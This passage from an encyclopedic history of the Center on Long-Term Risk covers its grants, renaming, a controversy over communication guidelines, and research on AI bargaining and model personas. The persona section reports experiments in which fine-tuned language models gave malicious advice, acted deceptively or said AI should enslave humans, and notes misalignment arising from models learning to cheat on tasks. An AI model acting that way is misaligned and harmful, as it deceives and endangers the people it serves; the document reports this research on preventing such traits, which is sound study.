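Some later grants were much larger. In October 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk fund gave the University of Michigan $251,060, more than all six 2019 grants combined, for Michael Wellman's research on designing and testing AI agents that bargain. The managers disagreed about the merit of this work too, but decided that it was worth the risk. By the end of March 2026 the fund had made 46 grants, and none of the original managers remained. The three grants made since the start of 2025 were for $5,000 or less each.

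### Workshops, advice and written research

EAF had promised one workshop on s-risks from AI and ran three. Junior researchers met for two days in Berlin in March. The May workshop near San Francisco brought together the most senior group, 21 AI safety and strategy researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind. In November, junior and more experienced researchers met for three days near London.

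Those 21 rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average and the logistics 4.5. They also estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. EAF calculated that figure as a weighted geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. For example, answers of 1, 4 and 16 have a geometric mean of 4 but an ordinary average of 7.

These figures are good evidence that the participants enjoyed the workshop, which matters if EAF wanted them to come back, but much weaker evidence that it reduced s-risks. People who give up two and a half days for a workshop probably expect to find it useful, and few can accurately judge how valuable their time would have been elsewhere. Data on what the participants worked on afterwards would be more informative. EAF said that the workshops had shaped some people's later research and drawn several researchers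 further into work on s-risks, but it gave no figures.

EAF also built its network by advising 13 people on working on s-risks, starting a newsletter for about 70 researchers and running an online discussion group.

Written research was the clearest disappointment. The staff said they had missed their targets for writing that they could publish or at least share with peers, although they were happy with their internal drafts and gave nine articles and working papers to workshop participants.

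"The Evidentialist's Wager", by Oesterheld, William MacAskill and three others, did appear. It argues that altruists should follow evidential decision theory even if they think it is probably wrong. In a large universe, many agents may reason as you do. If 1,000 others will choose as you do, the stakes are roughly 1,000 times as high under evidential theory as under causal theory, so even a 10% chance that evidential theory is correct could be enough reason to follow it.

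### The older projects

EAF handed its community building in German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups, as planned. In August 2019 its staff realised they had not done enough to keep national coordination in Germany running smoothly, and they had to put more resources into it for the rest of the year.

The Zurich initiative went better. The city agreed to raise its development aid by $5 million a year and to allocate the money according to research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness, apparently the first such requirement in Swiss law on development aid. The annual increase came from a project that EAF was winding down and is more than twenty times what the EAF Fund granted in 2019.

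Poker fundraising had also done better than EAF expected in its plan. It brought in $5.2 million in 2018, about 34% of it for charities working on the long-term future, and staff expected 2019 to be almost as good. EAF estimated that its service for making donations tax-deductible in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands was worth only $57,851 a year after costs, not counting the benefit of drawing donors into effective altruism, and began looking for someone to take it over.

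### Outside assessments

A yearly comparison of AI safety charities covered EAF's research in both 2018 and 2019. The 2018 edition praised Oesterheld's work on which decision theory an AI follows. Its writer was hostile to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, to which EAF had been sympathetic in the past. FRI's arguments for cooperating with people who hold other values had made the writer somewhat less worried.

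The 2019 comparison still judged suffering-focused ethics misguided, though it granted that FRI had approached the subject thoughtfully. It found that FRI researchers had not been lead authors on any work directly relevant to AI alignment that year, compared with four papers the year before. This count leaves out workshops and private drafts, but it matches EAF's own view of its output. The writer was less concerned than before that donations for s-risk research would go to EAF's other projects, since few of those were left.

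*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) assessed CLR after the change of name. Sempere said he was confused and thought a fair evaluation would require a deeper understanding of CLR's work than he had. He was not enthusiastic about its research agenda, which had attracted few comments online, and had the impression that CLR was rather cut off from similar groups. CLR planned to work in 2021 on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, but Sempere cited an argument that this area was not especially neglected.

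Sempere praised CLR's openness about money. CLR expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff. Some commenters thought this surprisingly large compared with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had about 19 staff and a budget of about $3 million. CLR's budget per person was lower, however, at roughly $134,000 against $158,000.

Sempere was most impressed by the help CLR had given to junior researchers, including some who did not give special weight to suffering. One of his two examples was Jaime Sevilla. The fund's managers might have turned Sevilla down in 2019 if they had not liked his draft paper on quantum computing and AI alignment.

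## From the foundation to the Center on Long-Term Risk

### The move to London and the new name

In 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. The directors expected to attract and keep staff more easily there, and to work more closely with researchers in London and Oxford. They had also studied what made some research groups unusually innovative, and concluded that their own researchers should work in one place and have a leader.

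The move was expensive, partly because EAF had been using free office space in Berlin. Its 2020 budget was $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, or about $134,000 each, compared with $77,000 each in the plan for 2019. The directors admitted that they had explained the decision badly to some people, who then thought nobody had considered it carefully.

The new name followed on 6 March 2020. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), staff called the name "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for such a small group. British law restricts the word "institute", and the word suggested that they mainly wrote academic papers, when they also made grants and ran workshops. They had chosen the name "Effective Altruism Foundation" for their work coordinating effective altruists in German-speaking countries, which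 they no longer did. People in Britain could also easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Staff and community members suggested more than 600 new names. The chosen name doesn't mention suffering, because staff had found that academics associated the word with direct charity or activism. They used the word in the tagline and mission statement instead. By 2026, the mission statement no longer included it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* gives the mission as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and mentions suffering only under the organisation's values.

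EAF remained the legal entity until CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, EAF stopped operating in 2025.

### The communication guidelines and the Open Philanthropy grant

Until 2018, people working on s-risks and people working on extinction risks had collaborated little, although both groups worried about AI. EAF tried to bring them together through an agreement with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. EAF and Beckstead each wrote guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future, and they sent out the two documents together in 2019.

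Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* asked organisations that wrote about existential risks to pay more attention to the concerns of people with suffering-focused views, in particular by mentioning s-risks and futures in which humanity survives but much goes wrong. MIRI, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism endorsed the guidelines, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

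Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) addressed *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* to people who already focused on suffering. Simon Knutsson (2019), a doctoral student in philosophy who had worked at FRI, published extracts. EAF feared that a certain combination of beliefs, including the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good, could lead someone to do harm. It therefore advised authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It advised those who wanted to discuss the deeper questions anyway to include some of the best arguments against their own position, and suggested they could cite Beckstead's dissertation. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications.

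In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Each year's share was about half of EAF's 2020 budget. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, which it thought could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant.

Knutsson had gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, and he asked both organisations whether this was so. He reported that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page, and wrote in a separate account that Torges declined to answer. But EAF's directors counted the grant among the benefits they expected from the guidelines. This makes it hard to treat the two as unrelated, though it doesn't prove that the grant was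 formally conditional on the guidelines.

Knutsson objected that people were using money and connections to suppress a view in moral philosophy. Torges had also asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper "The World Destruction Argument", which a journal had already accepted. Critics often object that someone who cares only about suffering should want to destroy the world. Knutsson replies in the paper that classical utilitarians face a similar problem, since their view could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. He therefore doubted that fear of violence fully explained why the guidelines discouraged only pessimism. He refused to change the paper and asked EAF to remove him from FRI's website, though he did not accuse its staff of malice. In a Forum discussion of his essay, *problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*,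 one commenter dismissed his concerns as petty and thought it very reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world.

Another Forum reader made the milder criticism that Beckstead was asking classical utilitarians to discuss astronomical suffering, which they already had reason to worry about, while people with suffering-focused views had to present arguments against their own views. EAF replied that both documents asked authors to acknowledge moral uncertainty while honestly representing what they believed, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people. The reader partly accepted this, because mentioning s-risks is a real concession for someone who expects happiness to far outweigh suffering and might otherwise ignore them.

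The exchange still looks uneven, because an author who agrees to mention one more risk can still defend any conclusion, while one who agrees not to say that the future may be bad overall has given up a conclusion. In return, EAF gained access. Torges told Knutsson that EAF had commented on important 80,000 Hours articles and on Ord's forthcoming book, and that Beckstead had invited people to the May 2019 workshop. The directors later admitted that they should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

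### The 2020 research agenda

The research agenda that EAF had regretted not publishing in 2018 was mainly the work of Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics at North Carolina State University. EAF hired him part-time in 2019 and later made him research director. The agenda, "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", came out by December 2019, though CLR dates it to 2020. It concerns AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton shared EAF's concern about threats between AI systems and cited the Cold War as an example of how dangerous threats can be.

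| Topic | Example of a question | In the 2018 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Will one AI system dominate or will several compete, and will attack be easier than defence? | Yes, under AI governance |
| Credible commitment | How could AI systems convince each other that they will keep a promise? | Partly, through research on programs that read each other's code |
| Peaceful bargaining | Could surrogate goals prevent destructive conflict? | Yes |
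| Present-day AI | Can learning agents come to cooperate when each gains by defecting? | No |
| Humans in the loop | How will people who oversee AI systems behave when those systems deal with others? | No |
| Foundations of rational agency | How should an agent reason with limited computing power, or about agents it can't affect? | Yes, under decision theory |

The work on present-day AI was the most important addition, because it allowed researchers to test ideas they had previously studied only in theory. But the agenda left out the 2018 plan's research on how attempts to align AI can fail. Near misses, where an AI almost has the right goals, were now on a separate list of subjects that the directors thought very important but that did not fit the agenda. Malevolence and the treatment of digital minds were also on that list.

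### New leaders and a smaller organisation

Clifton became executive director and stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director, with Mia Taylor as interim research director. Taylor left in August for Forethought, another research organisation. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Summer Update 2025* that she was leaving largely because of a difference in values, as she does not hold suffering-focused views. Cook continued to lead the Center, and Niels Warncke led the experimental research.

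By the time the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote its *2025 Plans*, staff had decided to concentrate on experiments with language models, hoping to earn a reputation among AI companies and safety researchers. They considered studying how models develop characters, or "personas", how models behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI assistants could help with research on strategy. They chose personas. Studying long interactions was closer to the 2020 agenda, since it included measuring how AI systems negotiate.

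The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a fundraising target of $400,000 for 2026. The money would pay for computing, one to three experimental researchers, a strategy researcher and a community coordinator, and would keep reserves at 12 months of spending. Staff departures had forced CLR to cut back its community building.

By the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had gained one researcher, and another had left on a sabbatical that might become permanent. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that six of the eight fellows in that year's summer programme worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements.

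### Keeping safe Pareto improvements possible

The research on bargaining continued under Anthony DiGiovanni. His *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from April 2026, begins with an example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each learns what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand, with the same result as in Kokotajlo's commitment races.

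Each could promise to back down if their demands turned out to be incompatible. But an AI known to back down encourages others to demand more, so each might prefer to commit unconditionally.

An SPI makes failed negotiations less destructive while letting both sides keep their demands, so they don't have to agree on a fair division. Suppose A demands a 50% say in the values of a future AI, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could agree that if negotiations fail, both will try to seize control without using the device. Or they could agree to simulate a war and accept the result.

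DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by allowing the AI to adopt surrogate goals when it can't consult a human.

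Even when an SPI is available and would leave everyone better off, each agent may have reasons to refuse it. DiGiovanni described three obstacles.

- **The other side may demand more if you join.** Once failure no longer means doomsday, B might raise its demand from 80% to 90%, much as an insured driver may take more risks. A can protect itself by joining only if B's demand is the same as it would have been had A stayed out.
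- **An agent that refuses the SPI may demand more from those willing to use it.** A can't prevent this by attaching conditions to a deal that the other agent has rejected. It can offer the milder fallback only to agents that don't behave this way, so that they lose something by doing so. But this may not deter an agent that looks only at whether A uses SPIs, and ignores the conditions.
- **The two sides may want different SPIs.** If A insists on a simulated war and B on some other fallback, they have another bargaining problem.

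In 2024 DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé found conditions under which agents overcome all three obstacles. Each agent then does at least as well as if it had given in completely to the other's demands. If A demands 50% and B demands 80%, which is more than there is to share, A still gets the equivalent of at least 20% and B at least 50%. This is a strong result, but it assumes that the agents commit independently and can check exactly how the other would have acted in different circumstances. DiGiovanni wants to know whether surrogate goals could work without the second assumption, since it may be easier to verify an AI's goals than everything it would have done.

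He also plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs when they would clearly help, or misunderstand how they work. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. He hopes to share the results with safety teams at AI companies, although he thinks clear failures may be rare and may reveal little about future systems. CLR has since published a short report on its first tests.

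In April 2026 DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs. He was building a benchmark to track which parts of the research CLR could safely hand over to them. By the summer, a lack of staff was holding back the whole agenda, and CLR set up a four-week course in August partly to find people to hire. CLR's *Research* page now includes DiGiovanni's plans for 2027, which he says may change as experts comment on them.

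### Malicious personas

The work on personas returned to malevolence, which the 2020 agenda had left out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that an AI indifferent to people might kill everyone, but one that is spiteful, sadistic or eager to punish could have a reason to keep people suffering. CLR had previously tried to measure traits that make conflict more dangerous. It now wanted to understand how harmful traits arise, including those that could motivate cruelty outside any conflict, and how to prevent them.

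A persona, in this sense, is a set of traits that tend to go together. A language model learns about many kinds of character from the text it trains on. If developers then train it to show one trait, it may also show others that usually accompany that trait.

This could explain emergent misalignment, an effect that CLR researchers helped to discover. Jan Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. On questions unrelated to code, some of the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, with misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In that context, writing equally insecure code no longer suggested a malicious character.

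The training examples don't have to involve obvious wrongdoing. After Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters, it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

These experiments are good evidence that training can change a model's character in ways its developers don't intend. They are weaker evidence about s-risks, because the models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well, and a model that gives a cruel answer may have no lasting aim to cause suffering. CLR has done unpublished research closer to that concern, on whether training AI in zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings.

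CLR researchers also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers instruct the model to show the trait they don't want, and they remove the instruction afterwards. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the researchers told the model during training that it always spoke Spanish. Without that instruction, the model later answered in English, but still in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

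Inoculation prompting also reduced emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that it prevented the misalignment that can develop when models learn to cheat on tasks. But Maxime Riché and Warncke showed in 2026 that some of its apparent success may come from testing models without the instruction they saw in training, which can make them less likely to show any trait they learned. When the two rephrased the instruction, both the wanted and the unwanted traits carried over better. Prompts that resemble the original instruction can also bring back the unwanted trait. That would be a serious weakness in a safeguard against malicious AI, because even rare failures could matter a great deal.

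By the summer of 2026 CLR had decided to narrow this research to malevolent personas. Its recent papers had mostly been about how to make models learn some traits and not others, which is useful to AI safety generally but less specific to s-risks.

### Knowing when to intervene

CLR uses the term "strategic readiness" for research into when an attempt to reduce s-risks would help and when it might backfire. An SPI, for example, could backfire if developers expect their AI to use it and therefore let the AI demand 60% of a resource instead of limiting it to 50%. If the other side refuses to use SPIs, the higher demand makes an ordinary, destructive conflict more likely. The developers would then have done better to leave the AI alone, or to ensure that the prospect of an SPI didn't affect its demands.

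Researchers on this project try to identify the conditions under which CLR could safely act on its work on personas and SPIs, and the events that would show those conditions had been met. Most of their work is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how reliable their methods are. CLR planned to hire a researcher to continue the project in 2026, but by the summer it described only two research streams, personas and SPIs.

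CLR may face a harder problem than a shortage of staff. In "Bracketing Cluelessness" (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé argued that people who judge actions by all their consequences often have no idea which action is best, because distant effects are hard to predict. They explored ways of setting aside the effects people are clueless about, and concluded that doing so favours helping in the near term over trying to improve the far future. If they are right, CLR needs to show that it can predict the effects of its interventions well enough to justify its focus on the long term.
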